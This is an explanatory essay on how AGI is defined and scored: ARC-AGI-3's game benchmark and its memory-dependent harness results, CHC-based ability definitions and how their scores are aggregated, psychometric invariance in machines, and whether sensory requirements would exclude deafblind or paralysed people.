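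### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and a click. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to experiment, work out what the game rewards, and then plan how to get it. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are hidden and designed to differ from the public ones, with 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for the competition.

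Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people finished each game, although a typical person would not finish them all.

The score measures how economically a machine learns. For each level it finishes, the machine earns

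$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions it took and $h$ is the human baseline, roughly the median number among the people who finished the level. A machine that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished levels earn nothing. In a game with five levels, a machine that finishes the first three with twice the human number of actions gets only 10%. Caps limit what it can gain from a lucky shortcut.

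The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that at launch the human reference $h$ came from the second-best of ten players, and a machine got no credit for outperforming it. The foundation relaxed both rules in April.

Counting actions captures only part of Chollet's idea. It includes the experience a machine gains inside the game but leaves out what the machine learned in training and how long it thinks before each move. The foundation calls this choice "opinionated". Its advantage is that the same unit works for people and machines.

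The leading model at launch, Opus 4.6, scored only 0.50%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's study of 160 later runs, in which models often grasped a detail but missed the point of the game. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth move how to turn a container and how to pour paint, but it never worked out that it should line up the container before dipping it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated another game as a version of the arcade game *Breakout*.

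### What GPT-6 Astra could remember between moves

Forgetting may explain some of this apparent stupidity. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning (the working it produces before replying) after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

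The researchers kept the reasoning and had the system summarise old material instead of dropping it, a method they call compaction. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester had scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but others can check the result because the games are public and the settings are available to any customer.

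Chollet replied that testers may use general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepted that this could make companies' scores harder to compare, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The table shows these alongside earlier scores.

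| Model (2026) | Games | Harness | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, March | hidden | official | 0.50% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | hidden | official | 7.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | public | official | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Opus 5, July | hidden | official | 30.2% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | hidden | Standard | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
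| GPT-6 Astra, September | hidden | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Astra receives everything it needs to solve the game, but only the visible notes it writes carry over to later moves. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form the foundation can't read, and compacts long conversations. A harness built for ARC-AGI-3 might also supply strategies for the games, but the Provider Adapter doesn't.

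Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two scores come from different harnesses. With the simpler harness used for Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

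Which of Astra's scores to use depends on the question. The lower one is better for comparing companies because it doesn't depend on each company's own software. It also measures how well Astra can choose what to write down, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the human testers didn't have to forget their reasoning after every move, so the 99.9% is the fairer figure for judging whether Astra can learn these games as people do.

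At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. That median includes only people who finished the level, so it is a harder standard than the typical tester. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. People are still more efficient by other measures, such as cost. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

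It is unclear whether training aimed at the test helped Astra. The foundation released the first public games in July 2025, so OpenAI had time to build similar ones, though no one has shown that it did. As one safeguard, the foundation watches whether the gap between public and hidden scores narrows. But *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder. The gap will be hard to interpret until the foundation settles which description is right.

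### Why the foundation doesn't call this AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that even a perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability, and it repeated this when Astra came close to one. The benchmark's games have a narrow format, their rules never involve chance, and each has a fixed goal. Ordinary life often has none of these features. Somebody learning to run a restaurant can't undo her decisions, and may discover after a year that she was pursuing the wrong goal. On the foundation's definition, an AGI should be able to master the games, but a system that isn't an AGI might master them too.

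### Does each new version move the goalposts?

Critics might reply that people introduce a new test whenever a machine beats the old one, so no machine can ever succeed. The Scientific American headline *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* is a version of this complaint.

Replacing a test needn't change the ability it is meant to measure. If learners have memorised the six routes used by a driving-test centre, examiners can fix the test by adding new routes, and a pass will still mean that someone can drive a car safely. If they start testing people in lorries, they are changing the requirement, because driving a lorry is a different ability.

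The new versions of ARC-AGI seem mostly to repair flaws in the test. The foundation's definition of AGI still rests on Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. Gemini 3's knowledge of the colours used in the old puzzles was a reason to distrust those puzzles, whatever one thinks about how close AGI is. The foundation also began preparing the third version before machines had beaten the second. It showed the first games publicly in July 2025, during a competition in which the best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored only 24%.

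The critics are right, though, that ARC-AGI-3 requires players to explore and find their own goals, which the grid puzzles never did. One can argue that these skills were always part of learning efficiently, but including them is at least a broader reading of that idea. The critics are also right that the selection of tasks is biased. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim as finding tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". Machines will do badly at first on tasks chosen for that reason, so a low launch score exaggerates how far they generally lag behind people.

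Chollet suggested in December 2024 that the process should end when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. At that point, he wrote, AGI will have arrived. This gives the critics a definite standard to hold him to, although failing to think of such a task doesn't prove that none exists.

Even a justified change to the test doesn't help in a bet or a contract, because the loser can't demand a better test after the machine has reached the agreed score.

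The next version of ARC-AGI may be harder to defend as a repair. ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). Most people have never invented anything important or improved an AI system. If the new tasks are hard for people too, Chollet's stopping rule won't apply. A machine could then fail at something that few of the foundation's testers could do.

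## How is AGI defined and scored by human cognitive abilities?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores a machine on ten separate abilities, adapted from a list that psychologists developed to describe people. The paper places ARC-AGI's puzzles under just one of these abilities, since intelligent people can not only solve unfamiliar problems but also remember yesterday's conversations, follow films and guess what other people are thinking.

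### How psychologists mapped human abilities

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked quite different. He suggested that a single hidden quantity, which he called *g* for general intelligence, influenced all the scores. *Factor analysis* is a way to infer hidden quantities like this from the correlations between tests.

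In the simplest version, a person's score on test $j$ is

$$x_j = \lambda_j\, g + e_j$$

where

- $x_j$ and $g$ say how far the person is from the average, in standard deviations;
- $\lambda_j$ is the test's *loading*, or how strongly it depends on $g$;
- $e_j$ covers everything specific to that test, including luck.

If the tests have nothing in common except $g$, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings on $g$. Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and mazes at 0.48, and arithmetic and mazes at 0.42. Then the squared loading of vocabulary is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. The same method gives loadings of 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for mazes. Three correlations are therefore enough to work out how much each test depends on $g$, even though nobody has observed $g$.

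A reading test might have a loading of 0.7. If $g$ were the only link, reading and vocabulary would correlate at 0.56. If they actually correlate at 0.75, they must share something else, such as knowledge of words. Psychologists found many clusters of related tests like this. In 1993 John Carroll surveyed decades of such studies and arranged the results in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities in the middle, and narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of words, at the bottom.

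Kevin McGrew combined Carroll's layers with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Cattell had distinguished *fluid* reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from *crystallised* knowledge, built up over the years. McGrew's version of the theory has 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Most major individually administered intelligence tests now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

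The theory describes correlations, which don't by themselves show what causes them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) explains that psychologists still disagree about whether $g$ is a real mental capacity or just a convenient summary. Tests might correlate merely because each one uses many small mental processes, some of which are shared with other tests.

CHC can also miss abilities that nearly everyone has, which matters more when testing machines than when testing people. It is based on factor analysis, which finds abilities by looking at how people differ. If everyone had exactly the same amount of some ability, no test score would vary with it and no factor would appear. For example, nearly every healthy adult can tell a memory of last night's dinner from an imagined one, so a test of this would hardly separate one adult from another, but a machine might fail it badly.

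### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as a system whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. They leave out movement, touch and smell to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs, but they keep sight and hearing. Each of the ten remaining abilities is worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

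The table gives one sample task for each ability and the points that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned for the ability as a whole.

| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the $k$ for which $kxe^{-2x}$ integrates to 1 from zero to infinity | 4 | 10 |
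| On-the-spot reasoning | Decide whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list and then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall how the user's draft novel ended yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
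| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" rhymes with "gref" | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has several parts. For on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, a system can earn two points for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding other minds, one for planning and one for adaptation. The example for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by an unstated rule, which they must infer from being told whether each choice was right. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other minds, half marks for induction, and nothing for adaptation.

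The definition describes tasks, and people judge whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. It has no fixed dataset or automated scoring. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they advise graders to rephrase questions in case a developer has trained on the originals. This should make the definition last longer than any fixed benchmark, but it also makes the score depend on the graders' judgment. If one grader scores every ability one point higher than another, their totals will differ by ten points, a third of the gap between GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores.

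Using a theory that predates the dispute about AGI offers some protection against bias. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the ten abilities were listed before anyone graded a machine, so a company can't pass by choosing the ones its system is good at. However, the theory doesn't specify how to adapt the tests or how much each ability should count. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also starts from CHC but gives half the total score to sensory and motor abilities, so a program without senses or a body could score at most 50%, however well it reasoned.

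### How old the scores are, and what they missed

The scores date from October 2025 and cover GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only these two models, and nobody else seems to have published a grading of a 2026 model. The often-quoted 57% is GPT-5's score, so it describes a model that is more than a year old.

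In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott explain where GPT-5 lost points. Much of the loss was on tasks involving images. GPT-5 scored 70.8% on one test of spatial reasoning, compared with 88.9% for the average person. On a test of judging whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance.

Poor vision also lowered scores under other headings. Models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which one piece of a visual pattern is missing. When given a description in words instead of the picture, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Some of the points that GPT-5 lost for induction therefore probably reflect poor vision rather than poor reasoning. The ten scores are not independent evidence, because one weakness can lower several of them.

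A system can score 0 on an ability it partly has. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as facts. On SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions, it hallucinated in response to more than 30%. That is a bad result, but it made nothing up on most of the questions. Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often, so Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to solve the problem.

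They expect the same for everything except long-term memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. That threshold is more lenient than the definition's 100%, because a system could reach 95% with full marks on nine abilities and only half marks on long-term memory storage.

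### Ten faculties and no total

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a different list in March 2026. They criticized earlier proposals for leaving out parts of human cognition and making no robust comparison with human performance. Their list draws on mental tests, brain imaging and studies of patients. The patient studies help identify abilities that all healthy people share, because an injury can reveal an ability by removing it.

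Eight of their ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking, such as noticing that it is only guessing. Executive functions include planning and suppressing impulses that interfere with a goal. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine several of the others.

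Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list and would measure it separately, because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the total AGI score, so running a system on faster chips could raise its score.

The evaluation has three steps. First, researchers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, so that the system can't have trained on them, and should vary in format, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions but badly when it has to write the answer. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Second, a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Third, the researchers report what percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

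Comparing a system with a human sample produces results such as "outperforms 40% of adults", which are easier to interpret than GPT-5's score of 4 out of 10 for visual processing. The comparison still depends on the quality of the tasks. Burnell and colleagues want researchers to report how uncertain each result is, partly because a model can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

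They call the result a *cognitive profile* and don't combine its scores into a total. They also don't say exactly which profile would make a system an AGI. In their view, a system that lags behind people on even one faculty would not match the generality of human intelligence. But they would want further scrutiny even of a system that reached the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, because no sample captures everything that people can do. This caution is sensible in a research programme, but it leaves no definite way to decide whether a system is an AGI.

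The paper contains profiles of three imaginary systems but no real ones. Good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce, and many of the better tests in other areas are public. Burnell and colleagues launched a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to get people to build the missing tests. Until those tests and a human sample exist, the framework is a plan for measuring AGI and can't be used to determine how close any machine is to it.

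### When is a memory only a workaround?

GPT-5 scored 0 for storing memories, although a user could paste last week's notes into a conversation or let the model search old files. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions", in which strength in one area masks weakness in another. They argue that long prompts take a lot of computing power, can overload the model's attention, and won't hold weeks of experience. They also say that searching a database is no substitute for a memory that keeps changing as the system learns. They would accept an added module that continually adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

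This distinction is hard to apply consistently. GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that let it work through a problem at length before answering. It was using its skill at writing to make up for weak unaided logic, which sounds like a contortion too. Cost can't separate the two cases, since training a language model is itself very expensive.

Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that written reasoning does solve unfamiliar problems, while pasted notes stop working once there are too many. People also think in words and aren't penalized for it. This is a good reply, but it implies that graders should test for the failure instead of ruling out the method. For example, they could tell a system something in January and ask about it in March, after thousands of other conversations. Giving it no points for memory would be odd if it answered correctly because it kept excellent notes.

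Burnell and colleagues come close to this position. They judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information, regardless of the mechanism, and they would test the whole system with its built-in tools. They admit that if a system can search the internet, a quiz about historical events measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. They recommend at least giving the human participants the same tools.

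Testing the whole system also answers an objection about machines with several parts. Four programs might each be rather stupid but together converse, learn and plan as well as a person. Graders who tested one program alone would conclude that it wasn't an AGI and miss what the four can do together. Neither list of abilities requires a mind to be in one piece, so graders can test the four as a group.

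The objection is more serious when applied to machines that think in unfamiliar ways. A score of 100% might be sufficient for AGI but not necessary, because a very capable system might lack some human ability that it has no use for. Burnell and colleagues say some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that they set out to define human-level AI, so matching human abilities is the point. That is a fair defence, but it means a low score shows only that a system lacks human abilities, and the system could still be general in some other way.

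### Adding up ten scores

Burnell and colleagues don't calculate a total score, but they still have to combine results from many tasks into one score for each faculty. Anyone who reports a single number for AGI also has to combine the faculty scores. A formula for combining scores is called an *aggregation rule*, and different rules give very different results for the same system.

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points, which is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of ten percentages. GPT-5's percentages are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, so its mean is 57. With an arithmetic mean, each point gained in one ability offsets a point lost in another. But the same paper compares a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and by that reasoning excellent mathematics shouldn't make up for having no memory.

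Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of means that can be more or less forgiving:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When $p = 1$, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the $n$th root. When $p = -1$, it gives the harmonic mean, and as $p$ approaches $-\infty$, it approaches the lowest score. A system that scored 100 on one ability and 25 on another would get 62.5, 50, 40 and 25 under these four rules.

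Fourati doesn't choose one value of $p$ but averages over all of them from −1 to 1:

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

$C$ is high only if a system does well under both lenient and strict rules. Fourati calls it a measure of coherence. GPT-4 has a $C$ of 7 and GPT-5 has 24.

The table applies the rules to GPT-5's ten scores. The last two columns show what would happen if its score for long-term memory storage rose from 0 to 1 or 30 and nothing else changed.

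| Rule | Memory storage at 0 | At 1 | At 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 39 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 9 | 49 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Coherence, $C$ | 22 | 36 | 54 |

The coherence score in the first column is 22 instead of 24 because Fourati starts from an arithmetic mean of 58, not 57, and replaces every zero with a tiny positive number so that the formulas still work. This substitution is also why he reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 when the true value is 0. If he had chosen a number a million times smaller, he would have got about 4.

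The strict rules are appealing because a system with no lasting memory would be hard to work with, even if it were very good at calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could score 90% while having a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total. Such a system, with perfect scores except for a zero in memory storage, would have a coherence score of only about 36.

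But the strict rules are extremely sensitive to scores near zero, where the grading is least reliable. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 1 reflects little change in the model, yet it lifts the geometric mean by 39 points. A zero in this scheme may only mean that the system fell below a grader's standard. Letting one zero reduce the overall score to zero would be reasonable if it meant the ability was completely absent. The geometric mean also seems wrong for people. Someone with profound amnesia can still reason, joke and solve problems, but might receive an overall score of zero.

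The results also depend on what counts as one ability. Seven of the ten abilities include at least one part on which GPT-5 got no points. If graders took geometric means within abilities as well as between them, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning would fall from 70 to 0 because it missed the single point for adaptation.

Fourati supports the coherence score by comparing it with other tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to GPT-5's coherence score of 24 than to its 58. GPT-4's coherence score of 7 is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are on different scales, so similar numbers may be a coincidence. Opus 5 later scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, but few people would infer that its memory, hearing and speed were all close to human level.

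The choice of rule matters when people want to know how far away AGI is, or when they set the threshold below 100, as Khoja did. It doesn't affect whether a machine is an AGI under the original definition, because if no score can exceed 100, every one of these rules gives 100 exactly when all ten scores are 100.

### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

When two people get the same score on a memory test, a psychologist can usually conclude that their memories are about equally good. This inference requires *measurement invariance*, which means that the test relates to the ability in the same way in both groups. A simple model of a test score is

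$$x = \tau + \lambda\theta + \varepsilon$$

where $\theta$ is the true ability, $\lambda$ is how much the score rises with it, $\tau$ is the score of someone with an ability of zero, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Strong invariance requires $\tau$, $\lambda$ and the amount of noise to be the same for both groups.

Suppose a memory test gives people a score of $20 + 10\theta$, where $\theta$ is memory ability. Machines copy text easily, so they score $60 + 10\theta$. A score of 80 then indicates an ability of 6 in a person but only 2 in a machine. A ten-point gain still means the same improvement in both groups, but it would not if the slope $\lambda$ differed as well. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, adds that invariance can fail either because the test is flawed or because the trait works differently in machines, if they have it at all.

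GPT-4's scores suggest this is a real concern. It got full marks for working memory in text and no points for on-the-spot reasoning. In people, a small working memory limits reasoning, and the two tend to go together. Repeating and rearranging a list evidently doesn't test the same ability in a language model, which has the whole list in its input.

The clearest failures come from tests of personality and attitudes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study that gave three language models a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers didn't form the five clusters that human answers do. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The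 scores didn't match the models' behavior in practical tasks, and in some cases correlated negatively with it.

These results are less damaging to ability tests, which don't rely on a model's self-reports. If a system finds its way through a maze, it can solve that maze, but it is doubtful whether it can solve other spatial problems. The same inference is fairly safe for people because psychologists have spent a century checking it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes using a score to describe performance on a test, which requires little more than correct marking, from using it to predict something else, which requires evidence from new tasks. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each of the proposed faculties relates to practical work.

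### Is there a general factor in machines?

If machines resembled people in this respect, their scores on different tests should also correlate, and one factor should account for much of the variation. Krakauer looked for such a factor by treating AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. His data cover 39 models, from February 2019 to December 2025, and 14 benchmarks, but developers had published only 42% of the possible scores.

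He used principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis. Its first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. The more strongly the tests correlate, the more variation this component captures. If five tests all correlated with one another at 0.5, it would capture 60% of the variation, and at 0.9 it would capture 92%. In human intelligence tests, the figure is typically between 40% and 60%.

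For the 19 models with scores on five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, the first component captured 90% of the variation in scores. Part of this was because newer models do better across the benchmarks, so the scores rise together. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, with 591 models and 12 tests, had found about 66%.

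He also divided the models by release date, using four benchmarks.

| Release period | Number of models | Share captured by first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets this as the rise and fall of a general factor. In 2023 every company was training bigger models on more text, and all their abilities improved together. Later some companies concentrated on reasoning or programming, and models began to differ in what they were good at. This is plausible, but the final 64% comes from only four models, too few for his statistical test. The test also didn't confirm a second factor in any of the larger groups.

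He also suggests that abilities compete with one another once the general factor is accounted for. After he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. But the removal itself produces much of this negative correlation. When five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, as these did, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whether or not the abilities compete.

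A strong general factor shows that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. That could be true of a group of models that were all far below human level, so it wouldn't show that any of them had general intelligence. The models also learned from much of the same text, which might be why their scores rise together. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what they had found general *achievement*, since it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

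The study also does not test measurement invariance between people and machines, because no people took the benchmarks. Its five main benchmarks leave out hearing and lasting memory, which are among the abilities on which machines have been most uneven. A person who is brilliant at mathematics is very rarely unable to form new memories, so a psychologist can learn a good deal from a few tests. GPT-5, however, scored 100 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories. Until someone shows that machine abilities correlate as reliably as human ones, graders will have to test every ability separately.

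## Do requirements of sight, hearing or movement exclude some people?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing suggested building a machine with the mind of a child and then educating it. The machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, but this didn't worry him much. He thought the example of Helen Keller showed that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions "by some means or other".

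Helen Keller, an American writer, lost her sight and hearing to an illness before she was two. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, taught her language by spelling words into her hand. Keller later earned a degree from Radcliffe College and wrote a dozen books.

Turing was writing about how a machine might learn, but Keller's life also matters for defining AGI. The argument goes as follows:

1. Keller and many other deafblind people are generally intelligent.
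2. "General intelligence" means the same thing in a machine as in a person.
3. A condition is necessary for general intelligence only if everyone who is generally intelligent meets it.

So neither sight nor hearing is necessary, and a machine that can't see or hear may still be an AGI. The first premise is hard to deny, and the third just states what "necessary" means, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the second premise.

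### How far the argument goes

Keller lacked two senses, but she still had touch, taste and smell. *Language Writ Large* (2024) adds that she had normal use of her body, so she could handle objects and learn what to do with them, such as eating or naming them. So even if no single sense is essential, her life doesn't show that a mind could develop with none.

Some critics of language models make this broader claim about the senses. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) sets out one version of their argument, that language models don't genuinely think because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. Defenders could accept this for models that handle only text and point out that others process images and sound, or control a body. The paper tries to rebut the argument itself, but doesn't claim to show that language models can think. Keller's case doesn't settle that dispute,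 but it does count against a definition of AGI that requires sight or hearing in particular.

A similar argument applies to movement. In 1995 a stroke left the French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby able to move little except his left eyelid. He dictated a memoir by blinking when an assistant reading out the alphabet reached the right letter. But Bauby had already spent four decades moving around and learning from it, so children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, are better evidence. Many of them never crawl or walk, but they generally learn to talk and reason as other children do.

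Some of the concrete tests also require sight or movement. Bauby couldn't have made coffee in a stranger's kitchen or assembled a model Ferrari, and Keller couldn't have played an Atari game from the screen. Failing such a test therefore doesn't prove that a machine lacks general intelligence, though passing one may be impressive.

### What a blind adult could score

The scoring system that Hendrycks and colleagues propose gives 10 of its 100 points to visual processing and another 4 to visual working memory. They didn't grade any people, but under their weights a blind adult who lost those 14 points and got full marks on everything else would score 86. A deaf adult would lose 10 points for auditory processing and 2 for auditory working memory, and score 88. A deafblind adult would lose all 26 points and score 74.

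Other items in the paper's appendices also depend on sight or hearing. Two of the four points for induction require seeing Raven's matrices. Naming the objects in a slideshow, drawing as many patterns as possible in a minute, and recalling a visual design are worth a point each. The dual n-back test, worth another point, requires people to follow a stream of images and a stream of sounds at the same time and notice when an item matches the one two steps earlier. These items lower the blind adult's maximum by six points and the deaf adult's by one, for the dual n-back test.

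For some other items, the result depends on how the grader runs the test. These items include recalling a film, sorting cards, moving a pointer, recognising a celebrity or a song, and linking words to pictures or voices. A strict grader could deduct up to seven more points from a blind adult and up to four more from a deaf one.

| Test-taker | Maximum without the main sensory scores | Also without other items that clearly need the sense | Strictest grading |
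|---|---|---|---|
| Blind adult | 86 | 80 | 73 |
| Deaf adult | 88 | 87 | 83 |
| Deafblind adult | 74 | 68 | 61 |

These maximums follow from the weights and aren't anyone's test results. Under the strictest grading, a deafblind professor could score at most four points more than GPT-5's 57, although she can remember what she did last year and GPT-5 got no points for storing memories. With the geometric mean, her total would be zero because she would score zero for visual processing.

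Bauby would also lose points, even though Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills. They award 10 points for speed by comparing the test-taker with the average well-educated adult, and delays count against the time limit. The 6 points for fluency usually require people to produce as many ideas, words or drawings as they can in a minute. Another 3 points are for speaking naturally and holding a conversation without long delays. Someone who communicates by blinking could lose all 19 points, leaving a score of at most 81, and could lose more on other tasks that involve speaking or drawing.

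### Why sight and hearing but not touch?

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude touch and movement to avoid measuring sensors and limbs, but eyes and ears are sensors too. They could defend including vision because most of their visual tests measure what the mind does with an image after receiving it, such as recognising a dog or imagining a shape from another angle. But recognising a key by feel also takes mental work after the fingers sense its shape, so the same argument would support including touch.

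Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the psychological theory they started from, doesn't explain the choice either, because it includes abilities related to touch and movement as well as sight and hearing. The reason may be practical, since many current models can process pictures and sound but few can feel or handle objects. That would be a reasonable basis for designing a test, but it reflects today's technology more than the nature of intelligence.

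They also make an allowance for machines without hands. One speed test measures how quickly a person can use a mouse, and a machine may use a virtual one because they don't assume an AGI must have a body. This is sensible if the test is about directing a pointer. But a machine without eyes gets no such adjustment, and scores no points for visual processing.

Burnell and colleagues are more flexible. They write in a footnote that a system may not need to perceive every modality to behave intelligently, although each extra one would probably help. They also leave touch and smell out of their detailed list because it is unclear how important these senses are for intelligence. However, perception is one of their ten faculties, and a system has to match people on all ten to be as general as people are.

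Whether these two positions are compatible depends on how researchers calculate the perception score, which Burnell and colleagues leave open. If researchers average the results for vision, hearing and text, a system without sight will probably do badly, and the footnote will make no difference. If they count only the modalities the system has, a program that only reads text could get an excellent score.

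The human sample creates a similar problem, because a representative sample of adults will include some who are blind or deaf. An on-screen test would measure a blind participant's eyesight, but a braille version would break the rule that people and machines take the tests under the same conditions. Leaving blind people out would make the sample less representative. Researchers therefore need a way to decide which changes to a test are fair.

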